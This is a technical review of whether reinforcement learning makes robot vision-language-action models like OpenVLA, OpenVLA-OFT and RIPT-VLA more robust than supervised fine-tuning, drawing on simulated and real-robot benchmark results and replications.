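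On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot receives five instructions in a row, FiberTune raised the share of sequences completed from 61.4 to 72.1 percent for a VLA that had already trained on the benchmark. The average number of completed instructions rose from 3.84 to 4.12 with FiberTune but fell to 3.69 when the full representation was aligned. Using only the term that spreads information over many directions gave 4.06, so most of the gain did not depend on the teacher. Most of these results come from single training runs. On a real arm, success with a block colour absent from training rose from 15 to 20 of 32 attempts, which Lin and colleagues themselves call suggestive.

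Knowledge insulation addresses a different source of damage. Many VLAs, including $\pi_0$, attach a new network called an action expert to the VLM to produce smooth, fast movements. The expert starts with random weights, and in ordinary training its early errors also change the VLM's weights. Driess and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, prevented this by letting the expert use the VLM's features while its errors change only its own weights. The VLM learns about control separately, by predicting the same actions as text-like tokens, and continues training on image-and-text data such as captions.

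One of the tests on real robots involved putting household items into a drawer in a scene absent from training. The new method completed more of the task than the alternatives and followed instructions better than $\pi_0$, which in one example picked up a piece of rubbish when asked to clear away a spoon. On a table-clearing task, $\pi_0$ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. The advantage was less clear on DROID, a public set of robot tasks, where the new method scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and $\pi_0$ scored 0.49 ± 0.09. A model that kept training on image-and-text data could also follow instructions well without blocking the expert's errors. That data was particularly important for handling objects absent from training.

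## OpenVLA trained by PPO and OpenVLA trained on demonstrations

The repairs above were tested only with SFT. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines how RL affects a VLA's robustness. It compares two copies of OpenVLA, one trained on demonstrations and the other with PPO, under 15 changes to the task. The PPO policy was far better when the robot or the objects were in unfamiliar positions, and somewhat better with unfamiliar objects and instructions. When only the look of the scene changed, both policies' success rates fell by about the same proportion.

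### How OpenVLA turns an image into a movement

At each step, OpenVLA receives the instruction and one camera image, with no memory of earlier images. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, process the image, and the model converts their combined features into visual tokens, which are vectors like those a language model uses to represent words. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, takes these tokens and the instruction as input and outputs an action instead of text.

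The action is seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. A language model can only choose from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so OpenVLA's developers split the range of each number into 256 equal bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary to represent the bins. Each range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the values in the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen the bins. For example, if sideways movements ranged from −2.56 to 2.56 centimetres, each bin would be 0.2 millimetres wide.

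The model generates the seven tokens one after another, and the probability of the whole action is their product:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{7}p(u_i\mid o,u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

Here $o$ is the image and instruction, and $u_i$ is the token for the $i$-th number. SFT raises the probability of the bin that contains the demonstrator's movement and gives no credit for predicting an adjacent bin. PPO uses the product of all seven token probabilities in its ratio $\rho_t$. If the seven probabilities rise equally and the clipping limit is 1.2, each can rise by only about 2.6 percent in a round before the objective stops rewarding the increase.

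Training all 7 billion weights takes a lot of memory, so Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for both SFT and PPO. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to $W$. Leaving out a constant scale factor,

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 4,096, the two added matrices hold about 262,000 weights, or 1.6 percent as many. The shared dimension, 32 here and in the experiments, is called the rank. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without them. The trained matrices form an adapter, and removing it restores the original model.

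LoRA does not protect the model's features the way freezing an encoder does. Liu and colleagues attached adapters to every linear layer, so both kinds of training could change how the model processes images. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) got similar RL training curves with and without LoRA on a related model. However, with GRPO, a learning rate that worked with LoRA made the success rate collapse to zero without it.

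### The task and the two training methods

In ManiSkill, a robot simulator, an arm had to pick up the object named in the instruction and put it on a yellow plate. Each training episode used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, with the object and the plate placed at random within a rectangle. The policy received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate.

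The released version of OpenVLA did poorly in this simulator, so Liu and colleagues first gave it a short round of SFT on 140 demonstrations. This warm-up halved the steps PPO needed, but PPO eventually reached about the same performance without it. They attached a small network to the last layer of the language model to supply PPO's value estimate. The main training runs took about 42 hours on one A100 GPU. PPO also outperformed GRPO and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts. The team suspects that GRPO's comparison within a group becomes unstable when each action changes the situation for the next one.

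The demonstrations for the SFT policy came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. The team removed about a third of the planner's recorded actions because they hardly moved the arm, and a model that copied them often got stuck. They then tried datasets ranging from a few hundred demonstrations to 64,000. The baseline used about 16,000, the point where performance levelled off, so more demonstrations from the same planner would probably not have closed the gap with PPO.

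### Results of the 15 tests

Liu and colleagues changed textures and added noise in the vision tests by blending images into the camera picture, at 30 percent strength in the weak version and 50 percent in the strong one. The blended image shifted at every step. In the last execution test, the simulator moved the object to a new place at the fifth step. The success rates below are averages over three random seeds.

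| Category | Change | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Vision | New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Vision | Changing textures, weak | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Vision | Changing textures, strong | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Vision | Image noise, weak | 70.8% | 85.4% |
| Vision | Image noise, strong | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Semantics | New object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Semantics | New receptacle instead of the plate | 61.5% | 75.0% |
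| Semantics | New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Semantics | Choice of two familiar objects | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Semantics | Choice of two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Semantics | Extra receptacle as a distraction | 67.2% | 81.2% |
| Semantics | Choice of two new receptacles | 45.8% | 59.9% |
| Execution | New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Execution | New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
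| Execution | Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% |

PPO had the higher success rate in every test, including the visual ones. But it also did 16 points better in training conditions, so the categories are easier to compare by the share of normal success that each policy lost:

| Category | SFT: average success | PPO: average success | SFT: share lost | PPO: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
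| Vision | 64% | 77% | 18% | 18% |
| Semantics | 54% | 73% | 31% | 22% |
| Execution | 40% | 78% | 49% | 17% |

The execution results fit the theory of imitation errors described earlier. The planner's demonstrations contain no failed grasps and no objects that move partway through, so the SFT policy has no examples of how to respond to them. In recorded examples, it carried on despite position errors, while the PPO policy went back and tried again. Liu and colleagues' plots of the paths each policy took during training show that the PPO paths covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles, while the SFT paths stayed close to the planner's.

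On new objects, most of PPO's advantage came after the grasp. Liu and colleagues found that the SFT policy grasped the object in 82 percent of attempts and the PPO policy in 88 percent, a gap of 6 points, but the gap in final success was 26 points. In one example, the SFT policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Liu and colleagues suggest that PPO learned a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object, but their measurements point to a different explanation. Some of the improvement in the semantics tests may come from better control of the arm rather than better recognition of objects.

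Liu and colleagues hypothesise that neither method makes the policy robust to more visual variation than it saw in training. The results are consistent with this. Both policies had trained on 16 tables and lost only 6 to 9 points on a new one, but they lost 22 to 31 points with strongly blended images, which neither had seen in training. Strong blending also hides detail that any policy would need, so the tests do not show whether the larger drop came from unfamiliarity or difficulty. Liu and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly by varying the number of tables in training or adding blended images to it. The hypothesis does agree with the earlier encoder experiments, in which encoders learned from scratch performed better under kinds of visual change that training had included.

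### The starting checkpoint under the same tests

Liu and colleagues compared two trained policies, so their results do not show whether PPO changed weaknesses the model already had. Zang and colleagues took the warm-up checkpoint that Liu and colleagues had released, trained it further with PPO, and ran the same three categories of tests before and after this training, with 256 episodes per test.

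| Conditions | Warm-up model | After PPO | Drop before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 53.9% | 96.1% | |
| Vision | 38.8% | 82.0% | 15.2 → 14.1 points |
| Semantics | 35.9% | 78.4% | 18.0 → 17.7 points |
| Execution | 42.1% | 85.4% | 11.8 → 10.7 points |

All three weaknesses carried over almost unchanged in percentage points, because PPO raised success by 42 to 43 points in every category, whether or not the conditions matched those of training. As a share of success under training conditions, however, the losses roughly halved, from 28 to 15 percent for vision, 33 to 18 percent for semantics, and 22 to 11 percent for execution. Whether the weaknesses carried over or shrank therefore depends on the measure, but PPO did not make the model more fragile by either one.

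After the warm-up on 140 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 42 percent of the execution tests. Liu and colleagues' SFT policy, trained on 16,000 demonstrations, succeeded in 40 percent, although it scored 24 points higher than the warm-up model in training conditions. The drop from training conditions to execution tests therefore grew from 12 to 38 points. The two teams' scores are not perfectly comparable, but the difference is small. When Zang and colleagues retested Liu and colleagues' PPO policy, it scored 2 to 4 points higher in the changed conditions than in the original study. Much of PPO's advantage in execution therefore seems to reflect a weakness that training on many demonstrations made worse and PPO did not.

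### The 2026 replication

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated both kinds of training and tested ways of combining them. Their SFT policy did better than the original SFT policy, even though they trained it on 2,000 demonstrations for 7,500 steps, compared with 16,000 demonstrations and 60,000 steps for the original.

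Every run in the replication kept the warm-up model frozen and trained a LoRA adapter on top of it. Ordinary PPO began with an adapter that had no effect. Another run began PPO from the adapter that SFT had produced. Two more began with the blank adapter but used the demonstrations to guide PPO. One of these added a KL penalty, so that training maximised

$$J(\theta)=L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-\beta(t)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big]$$

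where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_o$ is the average over observations from the policy's own attempts. The other replaced the KL term with behaviour cloning, which is the ordinary SFT loss on recorded demonstrations. In both, the weight $\beta(t)$ stayed constant for 100,000 steps, fell steadily to zero by step 300,000, and stayed there.

Unlike the usual penalty, this one uses the SFT policy as its reference instead of the checkpoint from which training starts, and it disappears before training ends. The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty assumes the penalty is permanent, so it does not predict the outcome here.

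| Method | RL steps | Training conditions | Execution | Semantics | Vision | Average of changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| PPO from the SFT adapter | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
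| PPO with behaviour cloning | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The replication confirms the main result. After two million steps, PPO succeeded in 82 percent of the execution tests and SFT in 46 percent, while their visual scores were nearly equal at 76 and 74 percent. These similar visual scores mean something different than in the original study, because changing the scene's appearance lowered the PPO policy's normal success by 16 points and the SFT policy's by 8. PPO had improved a great deal in training conditions but had no clear advantage when the scene looked different.

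The replication's SFT policy also scored higher in the vision tests than the original, at 74 percent versus 64. Its shorter training may have preserved more of the pretrained visual features, which would fit the erosion Kachaev and colleagues measured. However, Poyarkov and colleagues changed both the number of demonstrations and the number of training steps, and they did not examine the features.

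### PPO from the SFT adapter

The most informative run in the table began from the SFT adapter, which gave it a large head start. After a million steps of PPO, it was still 12 points ahead of ordinary PPO in training conditions, but its success rate in the execution tests was only 51 percent, compared with 67 percent for ordinary PPO after the same number of steps.

This run gained 5 points over its starting checkpoint both in training conditions and under execution changes. The drop under execution changes was 36 points before and after PPO, so by the measure used throughout this comparison, the execution weakness carried over in full. The policy also kept the strengths of its starting checkpoint, with the highest visual score in the table.

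Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter becomes harder for RL to change once it has fitted the demonstrations closely. One possible reason is that the policy explores less. A policy that closely copies a planner gives most of its probability to a few movements, so it rarely tries anything else. It also already succeeds in most training episodes and, unlike a less skilled policy, seldom gets into awkward positions from which it could learn to recover. The plots of PPO and SFT paths in Liu and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but Poyarkov and colleagues did not report how varied the actions were in their runs.

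The run with the KL penalty was pulled towards the same SFT policy, yet it reached 79 percent in the execution tests, so imitating the SFT policy for a while was evidently not enough to pass on the weakness. The two runs differed in where the adapter started and in how long the influence of SFT lasted. With the penalty, the policy earned rewards and learned from mistakes while still learning to imitate, and the pull towards the SFT policy then disappeared.

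Poyarkov and colleagues trained most configurations twice and some only once, which seriously limits the evidence. The number of test episodes is less of a concern, because each execution score uses at least 192 episodes and has a standard error below 4 points. The choice of episodes is therefore unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between the two PPO runs. Variation between training runs could be larger, but the paper does not report it.

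The paper's results hint that success may vary widely between runs with similar settings. When Poyarkov and colleagues varied the initial strength of the KL penalty, average success in changed conditions was 77 percent at $\beta=0.6$, 63 percent at 0.3, 52 percent at 0.1 and 64 percent with no penalty. A very weak penalty should give nearly the same result as none, but success was 12 points lower at 0.1 than with no penalty. Either a weak penalty does real harm, for reasons the paper doesn't give, or two runs with almost the same settings can differ by that much. If they can, a gap of 16 points would be much less conclusive.

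The SFT policy was weakest in execution, better in semantics and best in vision. The run that started from it kept this order, while the ordinary PPO run did best in execution. This pattern is stronger evidence than the single gap, and makes it likely that the starting point's effect lasted a million steps. Whether it would last for two million is unknown, because Poyarkov and colleagues did not report a longer run. The weakness in execution came mostly from SFT, since the warm-up model lost only 12 points in the execution tests of Zang and colleagues. On this evidence, an engineer who wants to use both methods would do better to guide PPO with the demonstrations than to finish SFT first.

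### Tests on physical robots

The results so far all come from simulated robots, but Zang and colleagues also tested two simulation-trained versions of OpenVLA on a real Franka arm. The task was to pick up an object and put it in a bowl, using six objects absent from training. The SFT policy picked up the object in 3 of 30 attempts and never completed the task. The PPO policy picked it up in 13 attempts and completed the task in 8. The SFT policy tended to overshoot, while the PPO policy wobbled slightly but kept correcting the gripper's position, much as the simulated execution tests would suggest.

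A difference of 8 to 0 in 30 attempts is unlikely to be due to chance. But the real camera, the real arm and the new objects all differed from training, and the team did not test familiar objects on the same arm. The result therefore shows that PPO helped with the combined change, but not which part of it the policy handled better. The PPO policy's 27 percent success rate was also far below its rate in simulation.

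The 2026 version of *RLinf-VLA* describes a different test, closing a drawer. PPO started from an SFT checkpoint trained on 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, so this test does compare a policy with its own starting point. Both policies closed the drawer in 8 of 10 attempts. The PPO policy pushed it more directly, without the needless rotation that the SFT policy had copied from human operators. PPO therefore improved efficiency under familiar conditions, but the test did not measure robustness.

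Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, ran larger tests on a Franka arm, using a method close to behaviour-cloning guidance. They trained OpenVLA on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations, then with PPO in simulation, adding an SFT loss to keep the policy close to the real demonstrations. For each method, they trained a separate policy for each of four real tasks. Average success was 9 percent with SFT on real data alone, 40 percent with SFT on the mixture, and 64 percent after PPO.

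They also tested robustness directly, though with a different VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, on a real pick-and-place task with new types of objects and new starting poses for the arm. Performance dropped least for the policy with RL under both changes, and dropped sharply for the policy trained only on real demonstrations. These are changes in semantics and execution, the two categories where RL had already helped in simulation, so the result extends those findings to a physical robot.

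Visual differences between the simulator and the real camera remained a problem. Without any real demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 6 percent of real pick-and-place attempts after RL. A separate policy trained in simulation with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds reached 11 percent, compared with 81 percent for the full method. Varying the simulated scenery therefore did not replace real images in this experiment, although the gap also reflects differences in how real objects and motors behave.

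Physical Intelligence avoids most of this gap by training on experience from real robots. Its $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025) is a VLA that learns from its own attempts and from corrections people make during those attempts. The training method, RECAP, estimates how much better or worse an action was than expected and gives the model this estimate as an extra input, so the model can learn from poor actions without imitating them. The company reports that the robots can fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled how many the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

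These figures measure speed and reliability on tasks that the robots had practised. The lower failure rate could come from better recovery after mistakes, which would match the execution results for OpenVLA, or from more practice in the same conditions. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the lighting or the objects and measuring how much performance drops, both before and after RECAP.

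## One robot model before and after reinforcement learning

RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with a further stage of RL, so the two models allow a direct before-and-after comparison. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested both under seven kinds of change, and the two success rates differed by less than three percentage points under each. On average, the weaknesses of the starting model carried over. However, OpenVLA-OFT already completed about 97 percent of the unchanged tasks, so it had little left to learn from RL.

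### The starting checkpoint

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several future actions in a single pass, as continuous numbers, instead of generating one token at a time. SFT trains it to minimise the absolute difference between its predicted actions and the demonstrated ones. The model also receives images from a second camera on the robot's wrist.

Both models trained on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks and 50 demonstrations per task. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to move a bowl from various places to a plate. In the Object suite, the robot puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. The Goal suite has ten goals in one scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

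The comparison is informative only if RL started from the same weights that Fei and colleagues tested. In their appendix, they name OpenVLA-OFT as RIPT-VLA's base model. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), who introduced RIPT-VLA in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, report starting from the official checkpoint for each suite. The right baseline is therefore the suite-specific version of OpenVLA-OFT, rather than OpenVLA-OFT_m, which Fei and colleagues also tested but which was trained on all four suites together. This makes the comparison four pairs of checkpoints, one for each suite.

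The two papers report slightly different normal performance for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues list 97.1 percent, while Tan and colleagues measured 96.7 percent when they ran the official checkpoints. Both papers give 97.5 percent for RIPT-VLA, so RL added either 0.4 or 0.8 points.

### How RIPT-VLA trains

RL needs a policy that can try different actions and assign each a probability, but OpenVLA-OFT outputs only one action. Tan and colleagues therefore added a small network that predicts a spread $\sigma_i$ for each number in the action, and treated the original output $\mu_i$ as the centre of a Laplace distribution:

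$$\pi(a\mid o)=\prod_i\frac{1}{2\sigma_i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|a_i-\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

This distribution suits the model because, for a fixed spread, making the demonstrated action more likely is the same as reducing the absolute error. The new network first trained on the demonstrations for 500 steps. In testing, the policy uses $\mu_i$.

Each round of RL takes starting positions from the demonstrations and makes $K=8$ attempts from each. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts:

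$$A_k=R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j$$

If seven of the eight attempts succeed, the failure has an advantage of −1 and each success has an advantage of 1/7. Training then updates the policy through LoRA adapters using PPO's clipped objective, without a learned value function or KL penalty.

As in GRPO, a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail provides no training signal, so the method discards it and draws another starting position. If OpenVLA-OFT succeeds as often in training as in testing, at least 76 percent of its groups ($0.967^8$) will contain only successes and be discarded. The policy learns only from groups with mixed results, all of which come from scenes with the usual camera, lighting and starting pose.

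The method can improve a policy far more when the policy starts with a low success rate. Tan and colleagues also applied it to QueST, a model with 20 million weights. In one case, QueST succeeded in 3.5 percent of attempts after SFT on a single demonstration of a familiar task in a new scene, and RL raised this to 97.2 percent.

### Results under seven perturbations

Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 changed scenes for each kind of perturbation, 500 per suite. Neither model had trained on them.

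| Condition | What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 97.1% | 97.5% | +0.4 |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the main camera | 59.7% | 58.3% | −1.4 |
| Robot start pose | Initial joint angles of the arm | 37.2% | 36.7% | −0.5 |
| Language | Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 80.1% | −1.4 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 85.8% | 87.9% | +2.1 |
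| Background | Textures of the room or work surface | 92.4% | 90.4% | −2.0 |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the image | 76.7% | 73.8% | −2.9 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1% | 76.5% | −0.6 |

With 2,000 scenes per category, the standard error of a difference is 0.9 to 1.6 points. The differences for light, background and noise are each about two standard errors, but light favours RIPT-VLA and the other two favour OpenVLA-OFT. The drop from normal performance grew in six categories, by at most 3.3 points. These changes are small compared with the weaknesses themselves, such as a drop of about 60 points when the arm starts in a different pose.

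Scores changed more within individual suites than the averages show. For their final benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed scenes that most models solved, leaving 10,030. On this harder set, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6 percent and RIPT-VLA scored 68.4 percent. The table below compares each suite's results with the normal success rates that Tan and colleagues measured.

| Suite | Normal: before / after RL | Perturbed: before / after RL | Drop before → after |
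|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% / 98.6% | 84.0% / 85.8% | 13.6 → 12.8 points |
| Object | 98.4% / 98.6% | 66.5% / 64.3% | 31.9 → 34.3 points |
| Goal | 97.9% / 99.0% | 63.0% / 58.0% | 34.9 → 41.0 points |
| Long | 92.9% / 93.8% | 66.4% / 67.5% | 26.5 → 26.3 points |

In the Goal suite, RL made the policy more fragile. Success fell from 93.9 to 74.2 percent when the lighting changed and from 92.5 to 79.7 percent when the background changed. Each category had about 280 scenes, so these losses are too large to be explained by chance in the test scenes. But the checkpoint came from a single RL run, and the losses might not appear in another run.

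Two other large changes may reflect an error in the data. With reworded instructions, success rose from 80.5 to 99.7 percent in the Spatial suite but fell from 99.0 to 80.8 percent in the Object suite. These changes are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be if someone had swapped two entries.

Even a small difference in average success can come from many episodes changing outcome. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) used the same benchmark to compare a 9-billion-parameter planner before and after RL. The planner directs a VLA whose weights stayed frozen. Success rose from 66.7 percent after SFT to 72.2 percent after RL. The planner succeeded in 1,547 episodes that it had failed before RL, but failed in 999 where it had previously succeeded. Counting the episodes where OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA have different outcomes would show whether they fail in the same scenes or only equally often.

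### Why the weaknesses persisted

The visual results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that PPO and SFT policies lost about the same share of their success when the scene looked different. The starting-pose results differ from theirs, because their PPO policy handled new poses far better than their SFT policy, while RIPT-VLA did no better than OpenVLA-OFT.

The different starting points may explain this. Liu and colleagues began PPO after only a short warm-up, while RIPT-VLA began from a policy trained thoroughly on demonstrations, much like the run by Poyarkov and colleagues that remained weak in execution. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a short stage of RL in unchanged scenes does little for the robustness of a policy already near ceiling performance. It cannot show what RL would do from a weaker checkpoint or in more varied scenes.

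Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, argue that ordinary RL does not control how sharply a policy reacts to disturbances. They bound the gap between an expert's return $J(\pi^*)$ and the trained policy's return:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le C\Big(\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\sum_i\delta_i+\lambda\epsilon_s+\sigma\sqrt d\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is the starting checkpoint's error relative to the expert, $\delta_i$ is the size of the $i$-th update, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the policy's actions respond when its observations change by $\epsilon_s$. The last term is random error in executing an action, which consists of $d$ numbers. Higher reward in undisturbed scenes does not necessarily reduce $\lambda$, so RobustVLA adds noise during RL and penalises both sensitivity to the observation and abrupt changes between updates. Zhang and colleagues report that this gives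 better robustness than earlier methods. The bound is too loose to predict a drop in performance, because $C$ can grow exponentially with episode length.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions. One rewording turned "push the plate to the front of the stove" into a request to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards the area for cooking. A model could handle such rewording either because it understands language well or because it ignores the instruction, in which case the wording cannot affect what it does.

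Two further tests distinguish between these explanations. A policy that relies on the instruction should fail when the instruction is blank and change its behaviour when the instruction names a different object. Fei and colleagues ran both tests on several models, though their discussion centres on OpenVLA-OFT and does not cover RIPT-VLA. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Object suite hardly changed. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In the recorded examples, the robot carried on with the original task, such as picking up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

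The training data explain how a policy can learn this. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. A standard inequality from information theory gives

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If each training scene always comes with the same instruction, both sides are zero, and a policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly without using language. RL in the same scenes does not correct this, since a policy that ignores the instruction still earns the full reward. *LangForce* (2026) uses an estimate of $H(\ell\mid v)$ to study this shortcut and trains the policy to avoid it.

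The suites differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. In the Goal suite, one scene supports ten tasks, so only the instruction can identify the right one. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The VLA $\pi_0$, combined with the paper's steering method, still succeeded in 96.2 percent of attempts in the Object suite and 79.0 percent in the Spatial suite, but in only 5.4 percent in the Goal suite. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave OpenVLA-OFT unreadable instructions. In the Goal suite, the model performed one default task, such as turning on the stove, whatever the intended goal. These results are hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report that blank instructions caused a significant loss only in the Long suite.

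Rewording the instructions produced the same pattern. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 99.0 percent of the reworded instructions in the Object suite but only 53.2 percent in the Goal suite, where it needs the instruction to do the task. RIPT-VLA scored 45.4 percent in the Goal suite. The averages of about 80 percent are therefore higher than the Goal scores because they include suites where the policy can do without the instruction.

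The text does affect OpenVLA-OFT. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version trained on all four suites, adding one irrelevant clause to an otherwise intact instruction. Success fell from 92.5 to 0.5 percent, which could not have happened if the policy ignored the text entirely. AVA-VLA, another VLA, failed almost as badly, while the other five models in the study kept 60 to 73 percent of their normal success rate.

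Other policies follow one part of the instruction and ignore another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on a real robot with two objects and one skill for each, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, then tested them with the skills swapped. $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, scored 96 percent on the original pairs and 38 percent on the swapped ones. It usually went to the correct object but repeated the skill it had learned for that object. The training data had only 16 demonstrations per pair and provided little information for learning objects and skills separately.

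### Memorised positions and the wrist camera

Fei and colleagues tested all their models on two kinds of layout change. Adding objects to the scene barely affected $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-Fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target lowered success considerably. The team concludes that the models had memorised where the target usually is. That fits the swapped-target test, in which the robot reached for the original object. However, a moved target also requires an arm movement that the demonstrations may not contain, so part of the drop in success could come from poor control.

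OpenVLA-OFT is not listed among the models that extra objects barely affected, but its overall layout score is within a point of RIPT-VLA's. If RL made the policy less sensitive to extra objects, the gain was either small or offset by a greater loss when the target moved.

Another test examined why changes in lighting did little harm to some models. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0, 43.6 and 67.3 percent of attempts. The wrist camera sees the object from close up, where changes in the room's lighting matter less. OpenVLA-OFT_w, a version trained without the wrist camera, scored 68.2 percent under changed lighting, compared with 85.8 percent for the standard version. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT_w scored 16.8 percent and the standard version 59.7 percent.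 Some of RIPT-VLA's apparent robustness therefore comes from the wrist camera.

### Newer models and harder benchmarks

RIPT-VLA was the only RL-trained model among the ten in the original LIBERO-Plus study. Several models have since scored much higher on the benchmark. Tsagkas and colleagues cite 84.6 percent for $\pi_{0.5}$, and *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7 percent for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 83.9 percent for VLANeXt. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 percent for ABot-M0.

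The table shows that total scores can hide opposite weaknesses. It includes results from *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *NF-VLA* (2026). The LaST₀ results come from *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the VLA-JEPA and Libra-VLA results come from *One View, One Action* (2026). Of the entries, only RIPT-VLA and the AgenticRoboRL planner had RL training.

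| Model | Camera | Start pose | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPT-VLA | 55.2% | 31.2% | 88.4% | 68.4% |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 69.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
| AgenticRoboRL planner | 65.8% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| NF-VLA | 57.0% | 53.8% | 96.9% | 72.6% |
| LaST₀ | 80.2% | 36.3% | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 63.3% | 67.1% | 95.6% | 78.0% |
| Libra-VLA | 68.9% | 48.8% | 97.9% | 79.5% |
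| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 72.0% | 76.6% | 96.1% | 84.6% |

Much of the robustness in at least one model comes from pretraining. *TBD-VLA* (2026) compared its model with and without large-scale pretraining. Pretraining raised success by 58 points under camera changes, 28 under image noise and 25 with reworded instructions. The pretrained model scored 83.5 percent overall.

Targeted repairs have also reduced failures under camera changes. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, which raised success under camera changes to 92.8 percent. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success when that pose changed remained at 30.3 percent. *Homeward* (2026) leaves the policy frozen and adjusts the camera image to be closer to the view the policy was trained on. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under camera changes by 15.1 points, but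 lowered it by 6.1 points when the camera had hardly moved.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 test a wider range of faults, but neither includes RIPT-VLA or any other pair of models that differ in RL training. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied 11 features of the robot's hardware in *LIBERO-RIG*, such as camera mounts, calibration and control rate, at five levels of severity. Across eight models, average success fell from 93 percent to 77 percent at the middle level and 51 percent at the highest. They also tested the OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint that Fei and colleagues had trained on altered scenes. When the main camera moved, this checkpoint succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the original. On every fault that did not involve the main camera, their success rates were within two percentage points of each other.

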